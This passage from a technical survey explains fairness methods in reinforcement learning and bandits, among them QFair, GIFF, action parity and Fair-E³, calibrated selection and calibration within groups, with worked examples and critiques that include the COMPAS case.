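| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0.00 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

RAVI had the highest Nash welfare throughout. Welfare Q-learning scored below simple rotation with two or three users and above it with four or five, when each turn was too short for the taxi to serve everyone. Welfare Q-learning did very badly on maximin, and rotation also scored higher than RAVI on that measure with two users. An exactly optimal policy can't score below rotation, so RAVI's approximations were probably responsible. The taxi world has no chance events and RAVI had complete knowledge of it, so these results show the value of good planning more than the ability to learn.

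### Adjusting a policy after training

All the methods described so far fix the welfare function before training or planning. But an organisation may already have a policy trained to maximise the total return and want to make it fairer without retraining it. Two methods from 2026 do this by keeping a running total and changing the agent's choices as it runs.

QFair, the method in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the trained policy π untouched and adds a small network that scores actions for fairness. The network's inputs are the state and the running total T, and its reward for each step is the change in generalised Gini welfare, W(T + r) − W(T). Over an episode these changes add up to the final welfare minus the initial welfare, so standard methods can train the network on recorded episodes of the old policy, with some random actions mixed in. When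 the system runs, it changes the action probabilities to

π′(a | s,T) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(λ × fairness score of a)

A larger λ gives fairness more influence.

QFair optimises a different objective from the one its paper states. The paper rejects expected welfare in favour of the welfare of expected returns, but the changes in welfare over an episode add up to that episode's welfare, and averaging this over episodes gives expected welfare. QFair also rescales the fairness scores in every state to have the same spread, so a choice that hardly affects fairness can shift the policy as strongly as one that affects it a great deal.

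In the two-species problem, QFair produced the most balanced populations and the highest minimum, even compared with agents trained on the welfare function from the start. It was much less successful in a grid world with four crops that differ in value and regrow at different speeds:

| Agent | Total harvest | Harvest of the worst-off crop |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 0.01 |
| PPO with QFair | 804 | 0.03 |
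| PPO trained on generalised Gini welfare | 483 | 52.12 |
| DQN | 530 | 0.09 |
| DQN with QFair | 639 | 0.22 |
| DQN trained on generalised Gini welfare | 619 | 0.05 |

The adjusted agents raised the total, but one crop still supplied about 90% of it and the worst-off crop supplied almost nothing, even though the paper presents the agents as both fair and efficient. Changing the odds of individual moves can't easily lead the agent to a neglected crop if the old policy almost never goes there. The method also requires the system to observe each user's reward separately while it runs.

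Kumar and Yeoh designed GIFF (General Incentives-based Framework for Fairness) for a central allocator that divides resources among many agents. Each agent reports a Q-value for each resource it could receive, and an ordinary allocator maximises the sum. GIFF first changes the Q-values to

(1 − β)Q + β(ΔF + δ × advantage × ΔQ)

Here ΔF is how much a fairness measure F would rise if the agent's running total grew by Q. The advantage is the agent's ΔF minus the average ΔF of the other agents that could use the resource. ΔQ is how much better the resource is for the agent than its worst option. The designer sets β, the weight on fairness, and δ, the strength of the correction.

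Suppose two agents have totals of 8 and 2, and F is the sum of the logarithms of the totals. A resource is worth 2 to either agent, and going without it is worth 0. ΔF is ln(10/8) ≈ 0.22 if the richer agent gets the resource and ln(4/2) ≈ 0.69 if the poorer one does. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the adjusted values are about 1.02 for the richer agent and 1.44 for the poorer one, so the poorer agent gets the resource, although the two were tied before the adjustment. GIFF needs no training.

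Kumar and Yeoh tested it on three problems:

- *Ride-sharing.* In a simulation of 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan on real morning requests, GIFF gave a better trade-off between service and equal numbers of trips per driver than an earlier method made for ride-sharing. At high fairness weights, one version of the earlier method left drivers' trips less equal than no adjustment at all.
- *Homelessness services.* The allocator assigned households to one of four kinds of help, using predicted chances that they would become homeless again. The researchers repeated the test for 38 ways of grouping households, such as by race or family size. For 90% of them, GIFF could reduce the Gini coefficient between groups by 60%, in return for some increase in the overall rate of return to homelessness.
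- *Sharing a job.* Four agents share one job for 100 steps, and each handover wastes a step. If one agent keeps the job, it earns 100 and the others nothing. Constant turn-taking earns 50 in total, and the best fair schedule earns 96, or 24 each. With suitable settings, GIFF came close to the best schedule without knowing how long the process would last.

Kumar and Yeoh proved that within a single round, the sum of the agents' separate ΔF values never overstates the true gain in fairness, for four common measures, and that raising β never lowers this sum. The proof leaves out the correction term used in the experiments. That term is essential in the job problem, because keeping the job always raises an agent's own ΔF, and without the correction no agent would ever give it up. Kumar and Yeoh found the right β and δ by trying many combinations.

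The proof also assumes that the Q-values are perfectly accurate. Even Q-values that are accurate under the old allocator predict what each agent will receive if that allocator remains in use, so they become less reliable the more GIFF changes who gets what.

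## Never favouring an action with lower long-term value

Action parity forbids the agent to favour an action over one with a higher Q-value. It therefore constrains the agent's individual choices, whereas welfare methods judge the returns that everyone ends up with. The rule compares actions by the agent's ordinary reward, so the designer doesn't need a welfare function or a vector of rewards. It is hard to satisfy because it applies from the first decision, when the agent doesn't yet know which actions are better.

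### The rule for bandits

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) introduced the rule for bandits. In one of its examples, a lender sees one applicant from each of k populations in every round and gives one of them a loan. The applicant from population j has details x_j, and lending to them has an expected reward of f_j(x_j). The lender has to learn the functions f_j, which can differ because the same details can mean different things in different populations. In college admissions, for instance, a test score may be less informative about a wealthy applicant who hired a tutor.

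If π_j is the probability of choosing the applicant from population j, the rule is

π_j > π_j′ only if f_j(x_j) > f_j′(x_j′)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the fairness condition must hold for every pair of applicants in every round. Two applicants with the same expected reward must therefore have the same chance of a loan. A population whose applicants are weaker on average may receive fewer loans, but a strong applicant from that population must not have a lower chance than a weaker applicant from another.

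A lender that already knew the functions could follow this rule without giving up any expected reward, by choosing at random among the applicants with the highest expected reward. This isn't possible while the lender is still learning the functions. The standard bandit algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), keeps a confidence interval for each option, a range that probably contains its true average reward, and picks the option whose interval has the highest upper end. This leads it to try options it has little data on, which speeds up learning. But the option it picks may turn out to be worse than one it passed over, which breaks the rule.

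Joseph and colleagues designed a fair alternative, FairBandits, for the simpler case where the lender chooses among k pools of applicants with fixed average rewards. It gives two pools equal chances as long as their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose the intervals are 0.60–0.80 for pool A, 0.45–0.65 for B, 0.30–0.50 for C and 0.10–0.20 for D. A and B might be equally good, so they must get equal chances, and so must B and C. A and C must therefore get equal chances, even though the lender is confident that A is better. FairBandits chooses among A, B and C at random and permanently drops D.

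These chains of overlapping intervals make learning slow. Over T rounds, the regret of FairBandits is at most about

√(k³T ln(Tk/δ))

which guarantees nothing useful until T is well above k³. UCB has a useful guarantee once T is around k. With ten pools, that is a difference between roughly 1,000 rounds and 10, leaving out constants.

Joseph and colleagues proved that no fair algorithm can avoid the k³ dependence. In their hard case, the averages of the k pools are spaced about 1/(3k) apart, and each pool has a one-in-four chance of tying with the next. Distinguishing such close averages takes on the order of k² observations of a pool. The learner must spread its choices evenly over the k pools until it can do so, which takes about k³ rounds. During those rounds its average reward is about 1/2, while the best pool's is at least 2/3.

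When applicants differ in their details, the time a fair lender needs to learn depends on how those details determine the reward. If the relationship is linear, the lender can learn in a number of rounds that is polynomial in the number of details d. Suppose instead that a borrower repays only if certain yes-or-no conditions all hold, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no previous default, and the lender has to discover which conditions matter. A fair lender may then need a number of rounds exponential in d, although the problem is easy without the fairness rule. This is because a fair lender has to know when its predictions are reliable, which can be much harder than predicting well most of the time.

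### Why long-term value replaced immediate reward

In an earlier paper also called *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017) extended the rule to MDPs by replacing expected immediate reward with Q\*. A rule based on immediate reward would stop the agent from favouring actions that give up reward now for more later, but an optimal policy often has to favour such actions.

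In the earlier example, lending to an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying has a lower immediate reward than refusing but a higher Q-value. A rule based on immediate reward would let the bank lend to this applicant at most half the time, whereas the Q\* rule lets it lend every time and forbids it from refusing more than half the time.

Let L(s,a,h) be the probability that the learner chooses action a in state s after history h. The exact rule of Jabbari and colleagues is

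if Q\*(s,a) ≥ Q\*(s,a′), then L(s,a,h) ≥ L(s,a′,h)

With probability at least 1 − δ, this has to hold in every round, for every state and pair of actions. They also define two weaker versions, each with a tolerance α. *Approximate-choice fairness* tolerates a small difference in probability:

if Q\*(s,a) ≥ Q\*(s,a′), then L(s,a,h) ≥ L(s,a′,h) − α

*Approximate-action fairness* tolerates a small difference in value:

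if Q\*(s,a) > Q\*(s,a′) + α, then L(s,a,h) ≥ L(s,a′,h)

Suppose a firm fills each vacancy from college A or college B. The Q-value of each choice is its long-term benefit to the firm's productivity, including its effect on who works there and who applies later. The table shows what share of vacancies the firm may fill from A.

| Rule | A and B equally good | A better by 0.1 | A better by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
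| Exact | exactly 50% | at least 50% | at least 50% |
| Approximate-choice, α = 0.1 | 45% to 55% | at least 45% | at least 45% |
| Approximate-action, α = 0.2 | any share | any share | at least 50% |

### A chain that takes a million steps

The exact rule can make learning exponentially slow. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with an MDP whose states s₁, …, s_n form a chain. The action "right" moves the agent one state along, and "left" sends it back to s₁. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1.

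If the last state gives a reward of 0.5, both actions have the same Q-value in every state, and the rule requires the learner to choose between them with equal probability. The learner can't rule this out until it has seen the last state, so it must choose this way at every step until then, and choosing "left" even once undoes all its progress.

To reach the last state from s₁, the learner needs n − 1 "rights" in a row. Let E_m be the expected number of steps it takes to get m in a row. The learner first has to get m − 1 in a row and then take one more step, after which it has to start again half the time:

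E_m = E_{m−1} + 1 + ½E_m, so E_m = 2E_{m−1} + 2

Since E₀ = 0, the values are 2, 6, 14 and so on, or 2^(m+1) − 2 in general. With 20 states, m is 19 and the expected wait is 2²⁰ − 2 = 1,048,574 steps. An unconstrained agent that always goes right needs 19 steps. Each extra state roughly doubles the fair learner's wait. With three actions, two of which lead back to the start, the wait for 20 states rises to about 1.7 billion steps.

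Approximate-choice fairness hardly helps. With α = 0.1, the learner may go right 55% of the time, which shortens the expected wait to about 190,000 steps. But each extra state still multiplies the wait by 1.8, so it grows exponentially with the number of states.

Under approximate-action fairness, the learner can go right every time. If the last state gives a reward of 0.5, the two actions tie, and this version doesn't restrict choices between tied actions. If the reward is 1, going right is better and the learner may favour it. In both cases it reaches the last state in 19 steps.

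Other problems are still hard under this version. Suppose two chains of n steps leave the same starting state, and only one ends in the higher reward. If the learner is in the wrong chain, continuing for another step delays that reward and lowers its return by 0.5γ^(n+1). As long as this loss exceeds α, the learner may not favour continuing until it knows which chain is right, so it must again choose at random. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this happens only in chains of up to 14 steps. In longer chains, discounting brings the loss within the tolerance.

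The worst-case wait therefore depends on how far ahead the agent looks, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, not on the number of states. Jabbari and colleagues state a lower bound of nearly k^(1/(1−γ)) steps for k actions. Their proof uses the single chain and fails there because the learner may always go right, but the pair of chains gives the same kind of bound.

### How Fair-E³ learns

For approximate-action fairness, Jabbari and colleagues designed Fair-E³, another extension of the E³ algorithm. It treats a state as *known* once it can accurately estimate the state's reward, its transition probabilities and the Q-value of every action there. It then works as follows:

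1. In an unknown state, the agent takes H random actions in a row, giving every action the same probability at each step. H is the number of steps after which discounted rewards are negligible. The state becomes known after enough of these random trajectories have started from it.
2. In a known state, the agent builds two simplified models from its data. Both merge all the unknown states into one that the agent can never leave. The *exploitation* model keeps the real rewards of the known states and gives the merged state a reward of 0. The *exploration* model pays 1 in the merged state and 0 everywhere else.
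3. It removes from both models every action whose estimated Q-value is more than α below the best in that state. The results are called *restricted MDPs*.
4. It finds the best policy in the restricted exploration model and simulates how likely that policy is to reach an unknown state soon. If this is likely enough, the agent explores by following the policy.
5. Otherwise it exploits, by following the best policy in the restricted exploitation model. Whenever it reaches an unknown state, it returns to step 1.

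The random trajectories are fair because they favour no action. In known states, every remaining action is within α of the best, so the agent may choose among them in any way. E³ itself can break the rule because it explores by taking the least-tried action before establishing whether that action is good.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, Jabbari and colleagues state that Fair-E³ becomes near-optimal after at most about

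n⁵ T\* k^(1/(1−γ)+5) / (min(α⁴, ε⁴) ε² (1−γ)¹²)

steps. Here n is the number of states, ε is the permitted shortfall, and T\* is the time the optimal policy takes to settle into its long-run pattern. With two actions and γ = 0.9, the factor k^(1/(1−γ)+5) is 2¹⁵ = 32,768. With γ = 0.99 it is 2¹⁰⁵, or about 4 × 10³¹. The other factors are also large. Even at γ = 0.9, dividing by (1−γ)¹² multiplies the bound by a trillion.

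The exponent in this bound also seems too small. By the paper's definition, a state becomes known only after a number of trajectories proportional to at least k^(H+4), and H is larger than 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, H is about 44, which makes the factor 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, instead of 32,768. The number of trajectories grows exponentially with H because a random trajectory of H steps has only a k^(−H) chance of following any particular plan. Jabbari and colleagues did not try to optimise the bound, and it describes the worst case, so a practical algorithm might do much better on ordinary problems, but they report no experiments that would show this.

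E³, which has no fairness rule, learns in a number of steps that is polynomial in 1/(1−γ) and all the other parameters. E⁴, the welfare-based algorithm of Cousins and colleagues, does too, because its fairness guarantee covers only the policies it outputs, whereas Fair-E³ must also be fair in every exploratory action.

### What the rule permits

The rule applies during learning because a job applicant whom a firm rejects while its algorithm is still learning gains nothing from the fairness of the finished policy, and some systems never stop learning. Jabbari and colleagues also point out that exempting even a small fraction of decisions could allow discrimination against an equally small group.

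In other ways the rule requires little, because it forbids favouring a worse action but doesn't require favouring a better one. An agent that always chooses at random satisfies it. The rule therefore also allows what Jabbari and colleagues call "conditional discrimination". Suppose groups A and B each have the better applicant for half of all vacancies. A firm that always hires from A when A's applicant is better, and tosses a coin when B's is better, never breaks the rule, but it gives group A 75% of the jobs.

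Approximate-action fairness, the version that can be learned in a reasonable time, is less strict. As the table for the two colleges shows, the firm may fill every vacancy from A even if B is equally good or slightly better. This version therefore gives up equal treatment of equals, the main attraction of the original rule. Jabbari and colleagues accept that the guarantee is weaker, but argue that it at least forces a firm to learn about unfamiliar groups before rejecting them. That would be an improvement on firms that reject such applicants while knowing little about them.

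The rule also compares only the actions available in the current state, without accounting for who has lost out before. Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether a version that applies across time would be much more demanding.

### Whose merit?

Q\* measures what an action is worth to the decision-maker. Suppose a shop's customers buy less from sales staff of one ethnic group because of prejudice. If the reward is sales, hiring from that group has a lower Q-value, and this definition of fairness allows the shop to refuse to hire from it at all. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because Q\* then adds up the effects of the prejudice over a longer period.

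Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, make this objection to merit-based definitions of fairness in general. They argue that these definitions treat whatever serves the decision-maker's objective as "merit", and so legitimise any inequality that the objective produces. Their formal example uses a different criterion, which requires the people selected from each group to have the same average merit. If merit is either present or absent and an employer can predict it perfectly, maximising profit automatically satisfies the criterion. The point applies to action parity even without perfect prediction. Some optimal policy always satisfies the exact rule, however little the state reveals about the applicants, because Q\* already averages over everything the agent can't observe.

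Kasy and Abebe also object that such definitions cover only what happens inside the algorithm. A firm that slightly favours applicants from a poor district, to make up for worse schools there, may reduce inequality in the wider population. The exact rule makes this unfair if those applicants have lower Q-values. Their other objection, that comparing groups hides inequality within each group, is weaker here because the rule can compare individuals.

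A defender can answer that the rule is meant only to stop a decision-maker from preferring one person over another without evidence, not to correct the reward. Dwork and colleagues had earlier proposed treating similar individuals similarly, which requires someone to define who counts as similar. Using the reward avoids that problem. A designer who distrusts the reward could apply the rule to another quantity, such as the borrower's credit score. But the policy that maximises profit might then break the rule even after learning is complete, in which case fairness would permanently reduce profit.

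### Equal chances or the benefit of the doubt

Action parity rules out the kind of exploration that helped under-represented applicants in the Fortune 500 hiring test. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) compared the firm's human recruiters with two algorithms. One uses supervised learning to pick the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other, a UCB algorithm, prefers the applicant with the more uncertain prediction when two predictions are the same.

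| Who selects for interview | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Share of those selected who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring rates are estimates, because the firm knows the outcome only for people it interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred the rest from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. Both algorithms also came out ahead of the recruiters under two other estimation methods with different assumptions.

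Neither algorithm satisfies action parity. UCB favours an applicant whose quality is uncertain, even though they may be no better than a familiar one, and supervised learning acts on small differences in prediction that may be errors. A fair learner would choose at random among all the applicants it can't yet rank. Jabbari and colleagues write that fairness generally requires "uniformity in the face of uncertainty", whereas most efficient learning algorithms rely on optimism.

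Which treatment is fairer depends partly on why the uncertainty exists. If a firm knows little about a group by accident, an equally good applicant from a familiar group can reasonably complain when UCB picks someone from the unfamiliar group instead. If the firm knows little because it used to turn the group away, the case for giving that group extra chances is stronger. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) argues that people in a minority group should not be disadvantaged by a model's uncertainty, especially when past exclusion caused it, and suggests that lenders explore in proportion to uncertainty. In the paper's simulations, this could improve measures of fairness without lowering the lender's expected benefit. An equal lottery removes the penalty for being unfamiliar, but it doesn't speed up learning about the group.

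Lee and colleagues warn that any random exploration can give two people with identical applications different results, which might breach European non-discrimination law in some cases. Customers may also reject the process, since whether people see a random procedure as fair depends partly on how familiar it is. These concerns apply to UCB-style exploration only where it adds randomness, but they apply directly to action parity, which often requires long periods of random choice. A bank would have to explain to a rejected applicant that it had chosen at random and that every applicant had the same chance.

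### Later versions of the rule

Few papers from 2025 or 2026 apply action parity to full MDPs, and most later work on it concerns bandits. Between the two is the *restless bandit*, in which each option has a state that can change whether or not the agent chooses it. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) uses one to model health workers who can contact only a few patients at a time. Each patient is either following a treatment or not, and contact makes them more likely to follow it. In a simulation with 100 patients and 10 contacts per round, a standard method that always picks the patients with the most to gain left almost half of the 100 patients uncontacted after 100 rounds.

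The SoftFair method first calculates how much a contact would improve each patient's long-term outcome, λ. It then chooses patients with probabilities proportional to exp(cλ). If two patients have λ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at c = 2 and a 99% chance at c = 10. By setting c, the designer therefore determines how often the health service contacts patients with less to gain. SoftFair assumes that the health service already knows how patients respond to contacts, so it avoids the extra time needed to learn under a fairness constraint, which is the main concern of Jabbari and colleagues' work.

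The formula that Li and Varakantham give also reverses the original rule:

π(s,a) ≥ π(s,a′) only if Q\*(s,a) ≥ Q\*(s,a′)

A strictly better action must then get a strictly higher probability. This excludes the permanent coin toss, and with it conditional discrimination. It also excludes giving everyone except the best candidate a probability of zero, which the original rule allows. But the probabilities can still be extremely small, so the formula doesn't guarantee that any patient is contacted within a given time.

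The clearest recent successor is *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), which covers bandits in which all options face the same context, as when a video platform chooses which creator to show a viewer. It requires the rule to hold in every round for every viewer who might arrive, including rare kinds of viewer the platform hasn't seen. For linear rewards, this raises the lowest achievable regret over T rounds from order log T to order log² T, an extra factor of about 14 for a million rounds.

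Fairness adds a factor of log T to the loss because the platform must be confident that one creator is better before favouring them. At round t, it can rank two creators with enough confidence only if their expected rewards differ by more than about √(log T / t). Otherwise, it must choose between them at random. The share of viewers for whom the difference is smaller than this is proportional to √(log T / t), and so is the most reward that a random choice can lose for each of them. The expected loss in round t is therefore proportional to log T / t, which adds up to about log² T over T rounds. A platform without the fairness rule can act on its best guess, whose error is only about 1/√t, so its total loss is about log T. The result assumes that each creator is clearly the best choice for some viewers, so that the platform keeps learning about all of them.

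This requirement slows learning far less in a bandit than in the chain MDP, mainly because the platform's choices don't affect which situations come next, so it never needs a long run of lucky choices to find out what an option is worth.

Zhang and Wang also show that a platform can have low regret and still treat creators unfairly. Suppose two creators are equally good, and one buys a small number of fake clicks. The platform may then favour that creator in a large share of later rounds. The platform's regret hardly changes, because both creators are worth the same to it, but the honest creator loses most of the audience. Zhang and Wang propose requiring stronger evidence before favouring anyone, based on how much manipulation the platform expects. If the total manipulation is C, the best achievable regret becomes log² T + C.

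Other recent work uses similar terms for a different rule. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) defines meritocratic fairness as choosing each option with probability proportional to its merit, measured by what it contributes to the sets of options chosen with it. Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024), in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, apply a proportional rule to restless bandits. Unlike action parity, a proportional rule fixes exactly how often the agent must choose each option. Calibrated selection measures merit by an option's chance of having the best realised outcome.

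## Matching choices and predictions to each group's outcomes

Action parity lets a firm always hire from a group that is only slightly better on average, or choose between groups at random even when one is far better. In *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017) objected to both and proposed calibrated selection.

Researchers also use "calibration" to mean matching predictions to average outcomes within each group, or setting safety thresholds separately for each group. Of the three meanings, only calibrated selection specifies how often the agent must choose each option.

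### Choosing each option as often as it would turn out best

Let r_a be the reward that option a would produce in the current round. Calibrated selection requires

π(a) = P\*(a), where P\*(a) is the probability that r_a is the highest of all the rewards

with ties broken at random. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one option always pays 1, and the other pays 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Their average rewards are 1 and 0.8, so action parity lets the agent choose the steady option every time. The risky option pays more in 40% of rounds, so calibrated selection requires the agent to choose the steady option 60% of the time and the risky one 40%.

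Liu and colleagues add a requirement called *smooth fairness*, based on the older idea of treating similar individuals similarly. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair of options must satisfy the following condition in every round:

|π(i) − π(j)| ≤ ε₁D(r_i, r_j) + ε₂

D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two reward distributions. If borrowers from one pool repay 80% of the time and borrowers from another 75%, D is 0.05. With ε₁ = 2 and ε₂ = 0, the two pools' chances of a loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points, so the lender may split its loans 55 to 45 but may not give them all to the pool with the higher repayment rate.

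Smooth fairness doesn't determine which pool should get the 55%, and an agent that always chooses at random satisfies it. It also allows any split when two reward distributions don't overlap. The steady and risky options, for example, never give the same reward, so D is 1. For two pools with repayment rates p₁ and p₂, calibrated selection requires choosing the first with a probability of exactly (1 + p₁ − p₂)/2, which is 52.5% for rates of 80% and 75%.

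*Fairness regret* adds up how far the agent falls short of these probabilities:

R = Σₜ E[Σ_a max(P\*(a) − πₜ(a), 0)]

An agent that always chooses the steady option adds 0.4 to its fairness regret each round, and one that chooses by tossing a fair coin adds 0.1. Shortfalls in different rounds don't cancel. If the agent chooses the steady option for 60 rounds and then the risky one for 40, its overall proportions are right, but its fairness regret is 60 × 0.4 + 40 × 0.6 = 48.

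### Learning the right proportions

No agent can be exactly calibrated while it is still learning. If the risky option gave a reward of 2 half the time instead of 40% of the time, the correct split would be 50-50. In the first round, the agent has no data to distinguish the two cases, so any split it uses will be wrong in at least one of them.

Liu and colleagues adapt *Thompson sampling*, a standard bandit method that picks options at random according to how likely each is to be the best, given the data so far. The usual version compares average rewards, so it ends up choosing the option with the highest average almost every time. Their version compares simulated outcomes. For options that either succeed or fail, each round goes as follows:

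1. For each option, the agent draws a plausible success rate from a probability distribution that reflects the option's past successes and failures.
2. It simulates one success or failure for each option at that rate.
3. It chooses the option with the best simulated outcome, breaking ties at random.
4. It observes the real outcome of that option and updates the option's record.

As the estimated rates become accurate, an option wins the simulation about as often as it would in reality, so the choices approach calibrated selection.

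With little data, two similar options can have very different estimates. Liu and colleagues therefore begin with uniform exploration, in which the agent gives every option the same chance until it has tried each one a set number of times. Equal chances satisfy smooth fairness exactly. The number of trials grows with 1/ε₂². In the worst case, their formula requires about 1,660 trials of each option for smooth fairness to hold within 0.2 with 95% confidence.

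Exploration isn't calibrated, so a longer phase adds more fairness regret at the start but leaves smaller errors afterwards. In their proof, with k options and T rounds, exploration contributes up to about k²/ε² and the later rounds about εT, where ε is the remaining error. The two are equal at ε = k^(2/3)/T^(1/3), which gives a total of about

(kT)^(2/3)

leaving out constants and logarithms. With ten options, the average shortfall per round is then about 0.46 after 1,000 rounds and 0.05 after a million.

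The theorem covers only options that succeed or fail, so it doesn't apply to the steady and risky options, which pay 0, 1 or 2. The method also simulates each option independently. If a recession makes borrowers in two pools default together, P\* depends on how their outcomes are correlated, and an agent that sees only the outcome of its own choice can't learn that correlation. A variant for *dueling bandits*, in which the agent picks two options and sees which one wins, gives the agent something closer to the information it needs. Its bound is k^(4/3)T^(2/3), because there are more pairs than options to try.

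### From outcomes to merit, and from bandits to MDPs

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, replaced the chance of being best with a merit function f that the designer chooses. The agent must choose each option with probability proportional to f(μ), where μ is the option's average reward. Their motivating example is a website that promotes new albums, where an ordinary bandit algorithm soon shows only the album with the most clicks, even if others are almost as good.

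Calibrated selection can conflict with Wang and colleagues' rule, although they describe it as a special case of that rule. If one option always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, calibrated selection never chooses the second, but their rule must sometimes choose it because every merit has to be positive.

Their fairness regret grows with √(kT). With ten options and a million rounds, the average shortfall is about 0.003 per round. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement over (kT)^(2/3) to no longer requiring smooth fairness in every round. The bound holds only if merit stays above some minimum and does not change too steeply with the average reward. If either condition fails, a tiny difference in average reward can greatly change the correct shares, and they prove that fairness regret may then grow in proportion to T.

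Sood and colleagues apply the proportional rule to restless bandits, where each option is its own small MDP. For a patient who is either following a treatment or not, they measure the benefit of contact as the difference between how often the patient would follow the treatment in the long run if the health service always contacted them and if it never did. Suppose contact raises one patient's frequency from 60% to 90% and another's from 90% to 95%. The benefits are 0.30 and 0.05, so if merit equals benefit, the first patient gets 86% of the contacts. With one contact per step, their method's fairness regret over T episodes grows with √(T ln T).

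This is still more restricted than a general MDP. The patients' shares are fixed, so someone who has just stopped treatment is no more likely to get a call than when they were following it. The rule can also be impossible to satisfy when the service makes several contacts per step. For example, if three patients have merits of 6, 1 and 1 and the service makes two contacts, the first patient would need a 1.5 probability of being contacted.

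Calibrated selection has no obvious counterpart in a general MDP, because the return from an action depends on the agent's later choices, which the rule is also supposed to determine. Errors from randomising at every step would also compound. If a task needs ten correct moves in a row and the agent makes each with probability 0.9, it finishes about 35% of the time.

### What the lottery costs

With the steady and risky options, calibrated selection earns an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 per round, 8% less than always choosing the steady one. This loss continues after the agent has finished learning, unlike the loss from action parity.

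The loss can be much larger with many options. Suppose a lender chooses among ten pools, one with a 90% repayment rate and nine with 50%. In most rounds several pools would have produced a repaid loan, and the rule breaks these ties at random. The best pool therefore gets only 18% of the loans, and the lender's overall repayment rate is 57% instead of 90%.

With the steady and risky options, calibrated selection picks the better one in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of rounds, compared with 60% for always choosing the steady option, because the agent makes its random choice without knowing how the round will turn out. The rule also gives equally deserving candidates unequal chances. The steady option has a 60% chance of being chosen in rounds where it is best, but the risky option has only a 40% chance in rounds where it is best.

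Liu and colleagues want each person's chance of being selected to match their probability of being the best candidate, so that a small difference in group averages doesn't shut anyone out. Calibrated selection loses reward only when the agent is uncertain who is best. If the agent's information about today's candidates shows who is best, it picks that candidate every time.

The argument is strongest when the options themselves benefit from being chosen and a poor choice does little damage, as with albums on a front page. It is much weaker for loans or medical treatment, where choosing an option that is worse on average can harm the borrower or patient.

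### Scores that mean the same in every group

Calibration within groups applies to predictions. Let Y be 1 if a person repays a loan and 0 otherwise. A score is calibrated within groups if, for every score v and group g,

P(Y = 1 | score = v, group = g) = v

Group calibration requires, for example, that 80% of the applicants with a score of 0.8 repay in group A, and the same in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that without this property a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

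Calibrated scores can still produce unequal error rates. In the table, each group has 100 applicants and the bank lends to everyone with a score of 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score of 0.8 | 20 | 50 |
| Applicants with a score of 0.2 | 80 | 50 |
| Applicants who would repay | 32 | 50 |
| Share of those who would repay that get a loan | 16 of 32 (50%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
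| Share of those who would default that get a loan | 4 of 68 (6%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but a good borrower in A is much less likely to get a loan, so the bank violates equal opportunity.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that better scores can't generally remove this conflict. They ask for two kinds of balance in addition to calibration: people who would repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who would default. Call these averages y and x, and let b be the share of a group that would repay. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to b, so

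by + (1 − b)x = b, which gives x = (1 − y) × b/(1 − b)

If b differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means prediction is perfect. All three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate b. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if one of these two cases holds approximately.

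Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for yes-or-no classifications, and applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

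In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have to be 1.63 times as high for black defendants. ProPublica had correctly reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were calibrated, and Chouldechova found that they approximately were.

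PPV can also differ between groups even when the scores are calibrated. Suppose the bank lends to everyone with a score of 0.6 or more. If group A has 50 borrowers at 0.6 and 10 at 0.9, 65% of them repay. If group B has 10 borrowers at 0.6 and 50 at 0.9, 85% of them repay. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives an algorithm that takes calibrated scores and finds the most accurate decision rule, possibly randomized, under which a decision implies the same chance of repayment in every group.

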